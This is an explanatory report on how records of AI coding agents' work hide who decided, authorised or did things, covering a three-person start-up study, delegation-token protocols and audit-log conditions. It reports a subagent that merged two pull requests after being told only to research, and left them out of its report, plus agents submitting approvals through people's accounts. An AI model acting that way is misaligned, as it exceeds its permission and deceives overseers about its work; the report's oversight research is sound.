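There is also no general way to show that a record is complete. If a PROV graph contains no link between the research subagent and the payroll folder, the subagent may never have opened the folder, or it may have done so without anyone recording it. Content Credentials partly address this, since C2PA recommends that a manifest declare whether it lists every action. But that declaration covers only what happened to the file, and it is only the signer's claim.

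Any of these formats can record that Ben reviewed the report. SLSA is the strictest because it requires a human reviewer, but the platform that checks this requirement receives only an approval from Ben's account.

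## Does the name on an approval show who decided?

When Ben's review agent approves the quarterly report, the platform records the approval as Ben's. His name identifies the *account*, the login through which the approval arrived. The *actor* is the person or program that issued the command, in this case the agent. The *decider* is whoever judged the report good enough to accept. Ben was the decider if he read the draft and told the agent to approve it, but the agent was if he left the judgement to it. When people issue their own commands, the account, actor and decider are usually one person. Manji used twelve weeks of work at Bashi AI, a London start-up, to examine what happens to a company's records when agents issue the commands.

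### How agents worked at Bashi AI

Bashi AI makes software that helps credit funds assess borrowers. The software reads confidential financial documents. Prospective clients asked how the company protected these documents, so it was preparing for a SOC 2 audit, in which an outside auditor examines a company's controls over its customers' data. One criterion is that the company authorises, tests and approves changes to its software in a controlled way. Bashi AI chose to offer review by a second person as its evidence, though the criterion doesn't require it. Its rule was that a change could enter the main branch only after an account other than the author's had approved it and an automated test had passed.

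The engineering team had three people, Manji (the technical lead) and two software engineers, and all of them used agents. Manji ran many sessions of Claude Code at once. An orchestrator session handed out work and merged the results, another session reviewed the engineers' pull requests and submitted approvals, and others wrote code. None of the agents had its own GitHub account. Each session used the account of the person running it. Manji's account could also change the protection settings, so agents using it could alter the rules they worked under.

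### Checking 786 merges

Manji collected all 786 pull requests that the team merged between 21 July and 16 October 2026, and linked 657 of them to agents. Only 229 carried an explicit marker, such as a co-author trailer. The other 428 came from the lead's account without a marker, and Manji inferred that agents had opened them. Saved session transcripts, which went back to 14 September, support the inference. They show that a session issued the command to open 330 of the 342 unmarked pull requests that could be checked. Counting only the markers would have missed almost two-thirds of the agents' pull requests.

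Manji also searched the transcripts for commands to approve or merge, and matched each command to the event that GitHub recorded shortly afterwards. A hand check of 30 matches found one error.

For each merge, Manji then tested two conditions:

1. An account other than the author's had approved the exact version that the team merged. This had to be the reviewer's latest verdict before the merge, and nobody could have dismissed it.
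2. The required test had started, finished and passed on that same version before the merge.

GitHub was supposed to enforce both conditions. Recalculating them from its records was a way to find merges that went through without meeting both. The table leaves out 63 merges from a bot that updates software dependencies.

| Period and destination | Merges | Met both conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Setup, to 27 September | 391 | 103 |
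| Transition, 28 September to 2 October | 59 | 41 |
| Enforced, from 3 October, main branch | 263 | 263 |
| Enforced, from 3 October, other branches | 10 | 4 |

After the company enforced its rule, GitHub showed a valid approval for all 263 merges to the main branch. For 192 of them, a valid approval came from an engineer's account. For the other 71 (27%), the only valid approval came from the lead's account, and an agent session had submitted each of these approvals. In 57 of those 71, the change also carried markers showing that an agent had helped build it, but GitHub still showed one person approving another's work.

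From 28 September onward, the lead's account approved 86 of the engineers' pull requests, and sessions submitted the approvals on all 86.

Manji sets out which source establishes each step for a pull request that the lead's account both approved and merged:

| Step | What establishes it | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing the change | Agent markers, and the opening command in the transcripts | How much an agent wrote |
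| Reviewing the code | The session's own review in the transcripts, and the engineers' survey answers | What any person read |
| Deciding to accept | Nothing | Whether Manji or a session decided |
| Submitting the approval | GitHub for the account, transcripts for the session | Nothing |
| Executing the merge | GitHub for the account, transcripts for the session or script | On whose instruction |

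The third row is the step that a two-person rule exists to protect. Even the transcripts, which most companies would not have readily available, do not contain the information needed to fill in that row.

### What the 71 approvals show

Manji made some of the 71 approval decisions personally and had a session pass them on, and left others to sessions with instructions to look for faults. Nobody recorded which were which, so it is now impossible to tell how many of the changes went in without a human decision. An auditor would probably read all 71 approvals as decisions by the technical lead. By the end of the study, 43 of the changes had reached customers.

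An earlier incident shows more clearly how an account can mislead. On 19 August a subagent merged two pull requests, although the lead had told it to do research and take no action. GitHub attributed both merges to the lead. The subagent's report didn't mention them, so Manji learned of them from a routine query.

The other 192 merges are not a clean comparison group. Manji had no transcripts from the engineers' computers, and one engineer described using review agents to read the changes, run the tests and draft the reviews, then checking the findings and deciding what to post. The two engineers rated their agreement at 3 and 4 out of 5 when asked whether they read and understood every changed line.

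The 27% figure also depends heavily on how this team divided its work. Engineers' accounts opened 78 of the 263 merged pull requests, and 71 of those 78 relied on the lead's account for approval. If the engineers had opened twice as many, the share would have been much higher even if approval habits had stayed the same.

The study covered one company with three engineers, and the enforced period lasted only two weeks. Manji directed the agents, chose which incidents to record and managed the only two people who answered the survey. No auditor has assessed the evidence. However, Manji had little reason to exaggerate the main finding, since it weakens evidence that Bashi AI had planned to show its auditor.

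### Evidence from larger studies

*Collaborator or Assistant?* (Chung and Hassan, 2026) studied 29,585 pull requests from public projects that use coding agents. Automated accounts made 54 of the merges, or 0.24%. In 33 of those cases, a person had reviewed the change before the bot merged it. The other 21 had no recorded review. A person may have set up automatic merging in advance, or an agent may have acted alone, and the logs would look the same in either case.

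This does not contradict the 27% at Bashi AI. Chung and Hassan identified agents by the type and name of the account, so an agent using a person's login counted as a person. They also looked at who merged a change, not who approved it, and most of their data came from the middle of 2025.

Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, used the same underlying collection of pull requests but counted reviews. Of 33,596 AI-generated pull requests, 61% had no review. Among those with a review, 59% had reviews only from AI and 10% only from people. People took part in reviewing about 16% of all the pull requests, including those that AI also reviewed. Their part could be minimal, since the researchers counted a bare "thanks" as human review, and 28% of the human comments were instructions to an agent, such as a request to fix a failed check.

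Some of the apparent people in such counts are also agents. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) counted 283 pull requests from agents in the public software project crewAI. On 220 of them, a maintainer's account had posted a comment stating that a crew of AI agents did the review. On 162, no other account except the pull request author's had commented. The researchers could identify the agents' reviews only because the tool included this disclosure in the text. These were comments, not approvals, but they show that agents also post through people's accounts outside Bashi AI.

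Meta has gone further and lets software approve changes openly. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes RADAR, which combines fixed rules, a risk score and a review by a language model. It has reviewed more than 535,000 changes and merged more than 331,000. Engineers reverted RADAR-reviewed changes a third as often as others, and those changes caused production incidents one-fiftieth as often. Since RADAR selects changes that it rates as low-risk, much of the difference would exist even if its reviews were worthless.

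When a change merges through RADAR, no person judges that change, but people decided beforehand which changes could skip human review and how much risk to accept. A record can truthfully name that policy and whoever set it. Adams and colleagues report that RADAR is not allowed to approve a change written by a person if it touches code covered by the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the US law on financial reporting. The practice is spreading. InfoQ's *Meta Brings Code Review Auto-Approval More Mainstream with PyTorch GreenLight* (2026) reports that the machine-learning project PyTorch now lets an AI reviewer approve pull requests from the project's maintainers.

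### GitHub's rules for approvals and pushes

GitHub has separate rules for approvals given by Copilot, its AI assistant, and for approvals of Copilot's own work. *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (GitHub, 1 September 2026) covers the first case. Copilot can submit an approval that counts toward the number a project requires. The feature is off by default, and while it is off, GitHub treats Copilot's review as a comment that doesn't count. Administrators can turn it on for a whole organisation or a single project, and can limit it to certain files. New commits cancel Copilot's approval just as they cancel a person's.

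The resulting record is better than Bashi AI's because Copilot's approvals appear under Copilot's name. But a reader who sees only that a pull request met its approval requirement could still assume that a person had looked at it.

Under GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*, the person who asks Copilot for a change cannot give a required approval for it, so another reviewer has to. Without this rule, Ana could ask for a change and then serve as its independent reviewer. But the September notice mentions no exception for changes that Copilot wrote, so a company that turns on Copilot's approvals should check whether Copilot can act as the other reviewer of its own work.

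Neither rule would have affected the 71 approvals at Bashi AI, where Claude Code sessions worked through people's accounts.

A third measure concerns commits. Git doesn't check their author and committer names, so anyone who can write to a project can pose as somebody else. GitHub's *Push attribution for commits in limited public preview* (12 October 2026) announces that GitHub now also stores the authenticated account that *pushed* (uploaded) each commit. A new optional rule blocks a push if the committer's email address doesn't belong to that account. The preview is open only to GitHub's Enterprise customers.

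This makes it much harder for an attacker with a minor account to forge a commit from a trusted maintainer, but it does little about borrowed accounts. If the orchestrator pushes the quarterly report with Ana's login, GitHub will record Ana as the pusher, and the committer's address will match. The notice also covers only pushes, so it adds nothing to the record of an approval. Push attribution would help trace agents' work if each agent had its own account.

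### Would separate accounts fix the problem?

Manji's first remedy is to give agents their own identities. Bashi AI had not tried this, or the other changes to approvals described below, when the study ended, so the case for them rests on reasoning. With separate identities, all 71 approvals would have appeared under an agent's name. The account would then have matched whoever entered the approval, but the record still would not have shown who decided, because a session could be passing on a decision or making one.

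Separate identities would not stop those approvals from counting either. On GitHub, the permission that lets an agent open a pull request also lets it submit a review.

They could even remove information reviewers want. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners, most of whom reported less initial trust in AI-authored pull requests. Respondents gave more weight to the expertise of the person who prompted the AI than to the usual signs of authorship. A pull request from "report-agent" would hide that person unless the record also named who started the agent. The survey recorded self-reports, which may differ from how people review in practice.

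### Reserving approvals for people

The next remedy is to count only people's approvals. GitHub lets a project list the *code owners* of its files and require an approval from one of them. If the list contains only people, agents can still comment and approve, but their approvals don't satisfy the requirement. This is close to SLSA's requirement for two trusted persons.

Reserving approvals for code owners fails if an agent can still use a code owner's login. At Bashi AI, the lead's account belonged to a person, so it would have passed the check. Reserved approvals and separate identities therefore only work together, and the company also has to remove the agents' access to people's credentials.

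Similar tools can leave gaps, depending on their settings. Anthropic's *Claude Approvals*, the documentation for a product in public beta, describes a policy file that sets how many people must approve changes to particular files and where Claude may approve. If the policy requires one person, the author can be that person. A rule that lets Claude approve doesn't start a review by itself, so Claude can approve a change that neither a person nor an agent has examined. Anthropic lists these cases and explains how to require a review first, but a company has to know to do this.

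A rule that demands many human approvals can also make each one less meaningful. At Bashi AI, later commits cancelled 106 approvals in less than three weeks, 29 of them only because someone had brought the branch up to date. One engineer told Manji that approving an unchanged version again took "close to zero effort". Such an approval shows that a person clicked when they had hardly anything left to decide.

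### Recording the decision itself

If a session writes "the lead has accepted this change", the note is only the session's claim. Manji argues that a decision record is independent evidence only when it comes through a channel the agent cannot use. The simplest example is an approval that the person submits from an account no agent can use.

This would have divided the 71 approvals into those that Manji decided and those that a session decided. It would have added little clicking, since sessions submitted 88 approvals on the engineers' pull requests in 19 days, or fewer than five a day. Reading the changes properly would have taken far longer, and a busy lead could still have approved them all without opening any.

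Some decisions may not need a person each time. Manji could have recorded once, through the same protected channel, that a review session was allowed to accept routine changes by itself. Later approvals would then correctly list the session as the decider and Manji as the person who authorized it. An auditor might not accept this arrangement, but would have an accurate record to assess.

### What does "approved" mean?

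Even a genuine human approval can mean several things. For one engineer at Bashi AI, it meant having checked the agents' findings and accepted the change, without reading every line. Manji recommends that a team state what its approvals mean, which takes almost no effort and gives an auditor a specific claim to test.

It would also have helped with a problem that arose just after the study's cutoff. The same engineer approved two pull requests "with one precondition", which concerned a wrong figure that would otherwise pass as valid. GitHub recorded both as ordinary approvals, and the lead's account merged the changes before anyone had met the condition. Manji advises putting conditions in a formal request for changes, because the rule counts an approval in full regardless of its text.

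A definition of approval doesn't show whether reviewers follow it. Manji suggests periodically asking reviewers what they read and what they leave to automated checks, though people may give answers that make them look good, especially to their manager. The definition should also include the checks that find mistakes. Both engineers at Bashi AI said their reviews had mattered when they tested a change against something outside it, such as real data. If Ana's company had defined approval as having compared the main figures with the table of actual revenue, Ben would have found the 4.2 million by following that definition. If he had approved without making that comparison, his approval would have been clearly false rather than vague.

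## How can a record prove that a person authorised the work?

Authorisation, unlike approval, comes at the start of a piece of work, when Ana gives her orchestrator access to the company's folders. If the research subagent later opens a payroll file, the company will want to know whether she allowed it. The file server's log won't help if the subagent used Ana's own access token, because the log will show only her name. A PROV record can include the relation actedOnBehalfOf, but anybody can write such a record. A signed permission that names Ana and every agent it passed through would be better evidence.

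### Two names in one access token

The most established way to produce such a permission is OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange, defined in the 2020 internet standard *RFC 8693* by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues. The standard distinguishes impersonation from delegation. When a program *impersonates* Ana, its token makes it indistinguishable from her. Under *delegation*, the program keeps its own identity and the token names both of them. According to *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025), a white paper from the OpenID Foundation, agents often impersonate their users, for example by working through a web browser.

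An *authorisation server* issues the tokens. In Ana's case, the exchange would go like this:

1. The orchestrator sends the server two tokens, one that represents Ana and one that represents itself. (With only the first, the server could issue nothing but an impersonation token.)
2. The server checks both, decides whether the orchestrator may act for Ana, and issues a new token that names them both.
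3. The orchestrator passes this token to the research subagent, which exchanges it in the same way for a token that also names the subagent.

The research subagent's token might contain these invented values:

```
{
  "iss": "(the company's authorisation server)",
  "aud": "(the file server)",
  "exp": "(ten minutes from now)",
  "scope": "finance.read",
  "sub": "ana",
  "act": {
    "sub": "research-subagent",
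    "act": {
      "sub": "orchestrator"
    }
  }
}
```

Each entry is a *claim*. The first three give the issuer, the service that should accept the token and the expiry time. The `scope` claim lists the permissions, and the outer `sub` (subject) claim identifies the person whose rights the agents are using. The outermost `act` (actor) claim names the current actor, and each earlier actor is nested one level deeper. With this token, the file server could log the access under the research subagent's name and also record that the subagent was working for Ana.

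Jones and colleagues call the earlier names "informational only" and require services to ignore them when deciding what access to allow. The authorisation server can give the subagent fewer permissions than the orchestrator had, but the standard doesn't require it to. Cancelling Ana's original token doesn't necessarily cancel the tokens that agents obtained with it.

The server is also the token's only signer, so the chain is the server's record of who delegated to whom. Servers may keep that record differently. Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* that the standard lacks common rules for preserving, extending, disclosing and validating a chain over several exchanges. For example, if the orchestrator exchanged a token twice, one server might list the orchestrator twice and another only once.

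### A permission that Ana signs herself

South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, propose that the person should sign. Their design builds on OpenID Connect, an extension of OAuth that many websites use for logging people in. Ana first logs in to an OpenID provider and registers her orchestrator there. Three tokens then describe the arrangement:

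- The *user ID token*, which the provider signs, identifies Ana.
- The *agent ID token* identifies the orchestrator and can describe its abilities and limits.
- The *delegation token*, which Ana signs, authorises the orchestrator to act for her. It refers to the other two tokens, for example by their hashes, and should include an expiry time or a way to revoke it.

Because of those hashes, nobody can move Ana's permission to a different agent without invalidating her signature. A service can check all three tokens before it gives the orchestrator access.

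South and colleagues also address what the permission should contain. Ana might write, "Use the finance folder, but stay out of payroll." A language model would turn this into a list of folders and permitted operations, which Ana would correct before it took effect. Ordinary software would then enforce the list, so an agent that misunderstood the instruction still couldn't open payroll. South and colleagues don't settle how reliably a model would translate such instructions.

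Restricting an agent to certain folders is easier than restricting it to a task such as "draft the quarterly report". A folder rule would have protected the payroll files, but it wouldn't have prevented the mistake in Ana's report, because the table of sales targets was in a folder the research subagent was allowed to use.

Ana's signature shows only that somebody used her key. South and colleagues go too far in expecting it to ensure that she knowingly granted the listed permissions. They themselves warn of "prompt fatigue", in which people who see too many permission requests start granting them without looking at them properly.

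### Adding a signed hop for each agent

South and colleagues concentrate on the step from a person to an agent. Dalugoda (2026), in *HDP*, describes a format for the steps that follow, the Human Delegation Provenance protocol, from the New Zealand company Helixar. A single token starts with the human authorisation and gains one signed entry, or *hop*, for each agent that receives part of the task. A shortened token for Ana's report might look like this:

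```
{
  "hdp": "0.1",
  "header": {"session_id": "quarterly-report", ...},
  "principal": {"id": "employee-417", "id_type": "opaque"},
  "scope": {
    "intent": "Draft the quarterly report by Monday",
    "authorized_tools": ["read-finance", "write-draft"],
    "max_hops": 3, ...
  },
  "chain": [
    {"seq": 1, "parent_hop": 0, "agent_id": "orchestrator",
     "action_summary": "Plan the report", ...},
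    {"seq": 2, "parent_hop": 1, "agent_id": "research",
     "action_summary": "Find the revenue figures", ...},
    {"seq": 3, "parent_hop": 1, "agent_id": "drafting",
     "action_summary": "Write the draft", ...}
  ],
  "signature": "(root signature)"
}
```

The `principal` is the person who authorised the work. The `scope` records what she asked for and the limits she set. Both subagents have hop 1 as their parent because the orchestrator started both.

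The *issuer*, which could be a system at Ana's company, signs the header, principal and scope before any agent starts. This root signature is *s*₀. When the third agent joins, the signature on its hop is

*s*₃ = Sign(*k*, [*s*₀, *h*₁, *s*₁, *h*₂, *s*₂, *h*₃])

where *k* is the private key, *h*₁ to *h*₃ are the hops and *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the earlier hop signatures. Each signature therefore covers everything before it, much as each Git commit contains the hash of the previous one.

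In the March 2026 paper, a verifier carries out seven checks in order and rejects the token at the first failure:

1. The software supports this version of the format.
2. The token has not expired.
3. The root signature matches the issuer's public key.
4. The hop numbers have no gaps or duplicates.
5. Every hop signature is valid.
6. The chain has no more hops than the person allowed.
7. The session identifier matches the current session, so nobody can reuse the token for another task.

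A verifier needs only the issuer's public key, the session identifier and the time, so the checks work offline. If Ana's token passes, it shows that the issuer recorded a request from employee 417 to draft a report and that the orchestrator involved two subagents. It also includes a summary of what each subagent was going to do, but not which table the research subagent opened.

Changing the record has these effects:

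| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Somebody adds payroll to the authorised tools | The root signature fails |
| Somebody rewrites the research subagent's summary | The signatures on hops 2 and 3 fail |
| Somebody deletes hop 2 | The numbers jump from 1 to 3, and the signature on hop 3 fails |
| Somebody deletes hop 3 | The token passes |
| Nobody records the drafting subagent in the first place | The token passes |
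| The issuer rewrites the chain and signs it again | The token passes |

The signatures don't reveal the removal of the last hop, although the paper lists removed hops among the changes they reveal. No later signature covers the last hop, so deleting it leaves a shorter chain that is still valid. *Human Delegation Provenance Protocol (HDP)* (Dalugoda, 2026), the specification as revised on 6 October, treats a missing last hop as a separate problem from tampering. A recipient can sometimes notice that the last hop is missing, because the agent that sends a token should be the agent in its last hop. For example, if the drafting subagent sends a token that ends with the research subagent, a hop is missing.

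The last row of the table follows from a shortcut in version 0.1, where the issuer makes all the signatures with its own key. A valid hop shows that the issuer recorded the drafting subagent's involvement, not that the subagent signed anything. Dalugoda plans separate keys for agents in a later version.

The October revision also changed the protocol's purpose. HDP is now "not an authorization protocol", and services must not use its tokens to decide whether to allow an action. If the research subagent presented an invalid token to the file server, the server would record the problem for an auditor and decide about access by other means. Dalugoda therefore removed the expiry and session checks, so an auditor now needs only the public key to check a record's integrity. Narrowing the purpose is sensible, since a second access system beside the company's existing one would give attackers another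 target. But it means that HDP only records permission and cannot limit anything.

### Narrowing authority and signing the result

Muruaga (2026) points out in *Bounded Agents* that recording a delegation chain does not narrow the authority passed along it. A token could correctly list Ana, the orchestrator and the research subagent while giving all three access to payroll. In *AIP*, Prakash (2026) presents a protocol in which each agent can pass on only part of the authority it received.

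The Agent Identity Protocol (AIP) builds a token out of signed blocks. The first grants authority, each later one delegates some of it, and an optional *completion block* describes the result. The drafting subagent's finished token might read:

```
Block 0 (authority), signed for Ana
  delegate: orchestrator
  tools: read-finance, read-payroll, write-draft
  budget: 500 cents, maximum depth: 3

Block 1 (delegation), signed by the orchestrator
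  delegate: drafting subagent
  tools: write-draft
  budget: 100 cents
  context: "Write the quarterly report"

Block 2 (completion), signed by the drafting subagent
  status: completed
  result_hash: (hash of Sunday's draft)
  verification_status: self_reported
```

The research subagent would get a token with the same Block 0 and a different Block 1, which might allow only `read-finance`. If it tried to open a payroll file, the check would fail even though Ana's original permission included payroll. If the orchestrator tried to give the subagent a tool that Ana had never authorised, the verifier would reject the token. These limits work only if the file server makes the checks.

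Each budget limits one token and does not track total spending. The orchestrator could therefore give ten subagents 100 cents each, and together they could spend twice what Ana allowed. Prakash leaves it to the software running the agents to add up the spending.

The completion block links the authorisation to a specific piece of work. Anyone with Sunday's draft can compute its hash, compare it with the one in Block 2, and follow the blocks back to Ana's permission. If Ana edits the report on Monday, the company also needs the version history to connect the published version to Sunday's draft. The research subagent's figures would have their own hash in the subagent's separate token.

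A matching hash identifies the result but isn't evidence of its quality. The hash in Prakash's example starts with e3b0c4, as does the SHA-256 hash of an empty file. It is presumably a placeholder, but a real agent could sign a completion block for an empty report in the same way.

By default, the agent that did the work also vouches for it. Prakash's protocol allows, but doesn't require, stronger versions in which the delegating agent or an outside party, such as a human reviewer, checks the result and adds a signature. Ben could sign such a block after comparing the revenue with the source table.

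The subagent may also not have signed Block 2 itself. The orchestrator generates the key pair for short-lived subagents, so it could sign as the subagent unless the system prevents it from keeping a copy of the private key.

### How much do the checks cost?

Dalugoda states that a ten-hop HDP token is about 4 to 8 kilobytes and takes under 2 milliseconds to check, but describes no experiment behind either figure. The time is plausible, because checking one signature takes less than 0.1 milliseconds. A ten-hop token has eleven signatures, so checking them all takes less than 1.1 milliseconds, not counting the software's other work.

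Prakash measured AIP on a laptop, with versions written in two programming languages, Rust and Python:

| Measurement | Result |
|---|---|
| Checking a simple token for one handover | 0.049 ms in Rust, 0.189 ms in Python |
| Checking a chain of five delegations | 0.745 ms in Rust, 0.447 ms in Python |
| Extra size per delegation | 340–380 bytes |
| Extra time for a tool call over HTTP | 0.22 ms with a simple token, 0.18 ms with a chained one |
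| Extra time for a task with two agents running Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.35 ms out of 2,749 ms |

The language model took more than a thousand times as long as the checks, so speed is not a good reason to skip them. This conclusion should hold even though the last test had only ten runs and everything ran on one machine.

The security tests are less informative. AIP rejected all 600 attacks, but these were six kinds of attack repeated 100 times each. Ordinary signed tokens stopped four of the six. The other two, delegating too many times and leaving the `context` field empty, break rules that ordinary tokens don't have. Prakash did not compare AIP with a working OAuth system.

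### What a valid chain leaves open

Ana gave her permission before the report existed, so that permission can't be evidence that she read or understood the report. Her later decision to publish it needs its own decision record, made through a channel her agents can't use.

Somebody also has to connect the key to the person. In HDP, the issuer may be a system that signs on a person's behalf, and only someone with access to the staff directory can tell who "employee-417" is. If the orchestrator runs on Ana's computer while she is logged in, it may be able to request a new token in her name. The record would then show an authorisation that she never gave. Her company could require her to confirm each request on her phone, but she would have to do this while ill.

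The expiry time creates a similar conflict. Prakash recommends tokens that last less than an hour, so that a stolen one soon becomes useless. If Ana gave her instruction on Friday and the agents worked until Sunday, such a token would expire long before they finished. The company would have to issue a token that lasts longer or let software renew it without her.

Even when the chain of permissions is correct, the agents can lose track of what the person wanted. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) describes how an orchestrator summarises a request and gives a subagent only part of it, so that the final action is no longer tied to what the person authorised. Suppose Ana had asked for "actual revenue, not targets", and the orchestrator had shortened this to "revenue figures". Every signature would be valid, and the research subagent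 would have had permission to open the table of targets.

The October version of HDP is partly meant for this situation. It keeps Ana's request next to each agent's summary, so an investigator could find the step where "actual" disappeared. This works only if the summaries are accurate, and Dalugoda acknowledges that the protocol can't detect a misleading one. AIP requires every delegation to state its context, but a description as vague as "work" would satisfy the rule.

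Software can try to compare the meanings automatically. Patil (2026), in *SentinelAgent*, used a language model to test whether a subtask contradicted the original request. An off-the-shelf model caught 1.7% of malicious subtasks, and training it on 190 government examples raised this to 88.3%. But when attackers carefully reworded their requests, 20 of 23 got through. Patil concludes that such checks can only be probabilistic, whereas software can enforce limits on permissions exactly. An honest but careless summary might be even harder to catch, because "revenue figures" doesn't contradict Ana's request.

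### Which of these schemes are in use?

OAuth is used almost everywhere, and Token Exchange is a published standard. The newer formats for chains of agents are still mostly proposals with working code. *AI Identity* (2026), a review from April, found no widely deployed token format whose delegation chain others can verify cryptographically. HDP and AIP both have public software, but Prakash had not tried AIP in a production system, and Dalugoda reports no production results for HDP. Dalugoda also cites the 2025 AI Agent Index, which found that only one of 30 deployed agent systems, ChatGPT Agent, signed its requests cryptographically.

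The main protocols that agents use to communicate don't prove that a person authorised the work. According to Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *InterSAGE*, MCP doesn't define identities for agents. A2A, a protocol for passing tasks between agents, doesn't yet standardise delegation chains. MCP now has optional OAuth support, but a 2025 security scan that Prakash cites found no authentication on any of about 2,000 MCP servers. Surapani and colleagues report that Amazon, Google and Microsoft let cloud customers restrict an agent's tools or access, but that the service the agent calls receives only the agent's identity, not what a person delegated to it.

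Several groups are trying to standardise the missing parts through the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes internet standards such as RFC 8693. Anyone can submit an *Internet-Draft* there, and each version expires within six months, so a draft doesn't show that others have agreed to the proposal. HDP is still an individual submission. Prasad and colleagues, who work at companies including Oracle and JPMorgan Chase, posted their June draft with six profiles for delegation chains, some of which disclose only part of a chain. McGuinness (2026) proposed a more consistent use of the `act` claim in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, a version of which was due to expire on 1 November. Another draft, AIMS, covers agent authentication in general, but when Prakash reviewed it in early 2026, its authorisation section contained only the note "TODO Security".

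NIST is working on how to apply existing identity standards to agents. NIST (2026) took comments on the draft by Booth and colleagues until 2 April, including on how to audit agents and prevent anyone from later denying an action. According to the description of an Identiverse conference session, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, the draft drew more than 600 formal responses and a demonstration project was still planned. NIST has since started a series of blog posts on the subject, including Fisher's *Back to the Future* (2026) in August and Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026) in October.

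Ana's company doesn't have to wait for any of this, because it controls the agents, the authorisation server and the file server. It could give each subagent its own identity, use Token Exchange to put Ana's name and the agents' names in each token, and set the authorisation server to reduce the permissions at every step. The newer formats would be more useful if her orchestrator handed part of the report to another company's agent, since the two companies may have no authorisation server that both trust.

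## What must an audit log contain?

Only an audit log can show what Ana's agents did, because a valid chain of permissions shows just what they were allowed to do. The log contains only the details that somebody chose to record before anything went wrong. In *Auditable Agents*, Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) set out five conditions a log must meet before an auditor can reach a verdict and defend it. Some of them also helped develop implicit execution tracing.

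### Five conditions for a verdict

They write the verdict as

*V* = (*s*, *c*, *ν*, *r*, *σ*)

where *s* is the action under audit and *c* is the context in which it happened. The verdict itself, *ν*, is either "comply" or "violate". The last two are the chain of people and components responsible, *r*, and whatever protects the record from later changes, *σ*. Each of the five depends on a different property of the log:

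| Condition | Auditor's question | What Ana's company needs |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | The table the research subagent opened, and what it got back |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | The retries, handovers, refusals and approvals around that action |
| Policy checkability | Did it follow the rules? | Every field that the company's rules depend on |
| Responsibility attribution | Who or what was responsible? | The chain from the subagent through the orchestrator to Ana |
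| Evidence integrity | Is the record intact? | Protection against later changes |

A log can include every action and still be nearly useless. Suppose the research subagent read ten files, and the log has the time and the tool's name for each read but not the file's name or contents. The *action coverage rate*, the share of relevant actions that appear in the log, is 10/10. *Record fidelity*, the average share of necessary fields the log keeps for those actions, is 2/4. An investigator would know that the subagent had read ten files, but not that one of them was the table of sales targets.

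A log needs context because the same action can be innocent or alarming. Suppose Ben's review agent had rejected the draft twice for giving no source for the revenue, and the orchestrator had resubmitted it unchanged until it passed. If the log held only the final approval, the review would look clean. Nian and colleagues measure both the share of a run's phases that the log covers and the length of the missing phases, since one missing phase could be one step or a thousand. Neither number helps an auditor who can't tell whether a phase never happened or went unrecorded. Markers at the start and end of each phase might help, but the researchers leave this problem open.

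Responsibility here means the path from whatever carried out an action back to whoever started the work. Delegation tokens can supply much of that path. A log that stops at the orchestrator does not record the full path for Ana's report.

An audit log can have one of four levels of integrity. At level 0, anybody with access can change the log unnoticed. Level 1 is append-only, so nobody can delete or reorder entries. Level 2 adds a hash chain, and level 3 adds digital signatures that outsiders can check. Signing an existing log protects it only against changes made after the signing.

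A run counts as auditable if it reaches a minimum score on each condition. Nian and colleagues leave the minimums to each organisation and give no advice on choosing them, so a lenient company could call almost any log auditable. The coverage scores also require a count of what really happened, which can't come from the log itself. Ana's company would have to get that count from test runs or from a second source such as the file server.

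### How one missing field makes a rule undecidable

Checking a rule against a log has three possible results: comply, violate, or ⊥, which means that the record doesn't contain enough to decide. If *F*(rule) is the set of fields the rule depends on and *F*(log) is the set that the relevant entries contain, the rule is decidable only if

*F*(rule) ⊆ *F*(log)

One missing field is enough to break this, however many entries the log has. Suppose Ana's company requires a person other than the author to decide that a report is good enough to publish:

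| What the rule depends on | What the log contains |
|---|---|
| The version of the report | The hash of Sunday's draft |
| The author | Ana's account |
| The approval and its time | Ben's account, Sunday at 21:55 |
| Whether a person made the decision | Nothing |

Neither the company nor an auditor can show whether the company followed its rule, and adding more entries about file reads to the log wouldn't help.

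GitHub's records were enough to check whether Bashi AI's rule was followed, because the rule required only an approval from a different account. If the rule had required a human decision, the records would not have been enough for the 71 approvals from agent sessions. A company should therefore write its rules first and then work out which fields the log needs for checking them. This only works for rules that a machine can check, and no extra field would let software decide whether a report "gives the board a fair picture".

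### Is this much logging practical?

Nian and colleagues support their case with three sets of results, all from tools that members of the group built.

The security scanner Agent Audit found 617 problems in six well-known open-source agent projects and rated 269 of them critical. About 64% concerned tools that accept a model's output without checking it. This is at best indirect evidence about logging, because a program can have a security hole and still keep an excellent log. The scanner also raises false alarms. A later version reported 680 findings in another project, OpenClaw, and automated sorting dismissed 615 of them as likely false positives, mostly because OpenClaw trusts its plugins by design.

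The results for Aegis are more useful. It intercepts each tool call before it runs, then allows it, blocks it or refers it to a person, and writes a signed, hash-chained entry in every case. It blocked all 48 attacks in a hand-picked set, though that test is too small to show how it would cope with a determined attacker. It wrongly stopped 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. The median delay over 1,000 calls was 8.3 milliseconds, which is tolerable given that a language model typically takes between 1 and 30 seconds to respond. Its entries include a call's full arguments and output. They identify the agent that made the call but not the whole chain of instructions behind it, so Ana's company would see that the research subagent had opened the table of targets but might not see who had told it to.

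Implicit execution tracing supplies the remaining results and is a fallback for when the logs are gone, but no later analysis can restore a field that nobody recorded.

The group has not yet fully audited a working system, so the five conditions are still only a well-argued checklist. They have turned it into an *Auditability Card* of six questions, one for each condition and one about what happens when logs are missing. A company could ask any vendor selling it an agent the same questions.

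### Putting approvals in the same log

Many organisations keep technical events in one system and approvals in tickets and emails. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes a single time-ordered log for both.

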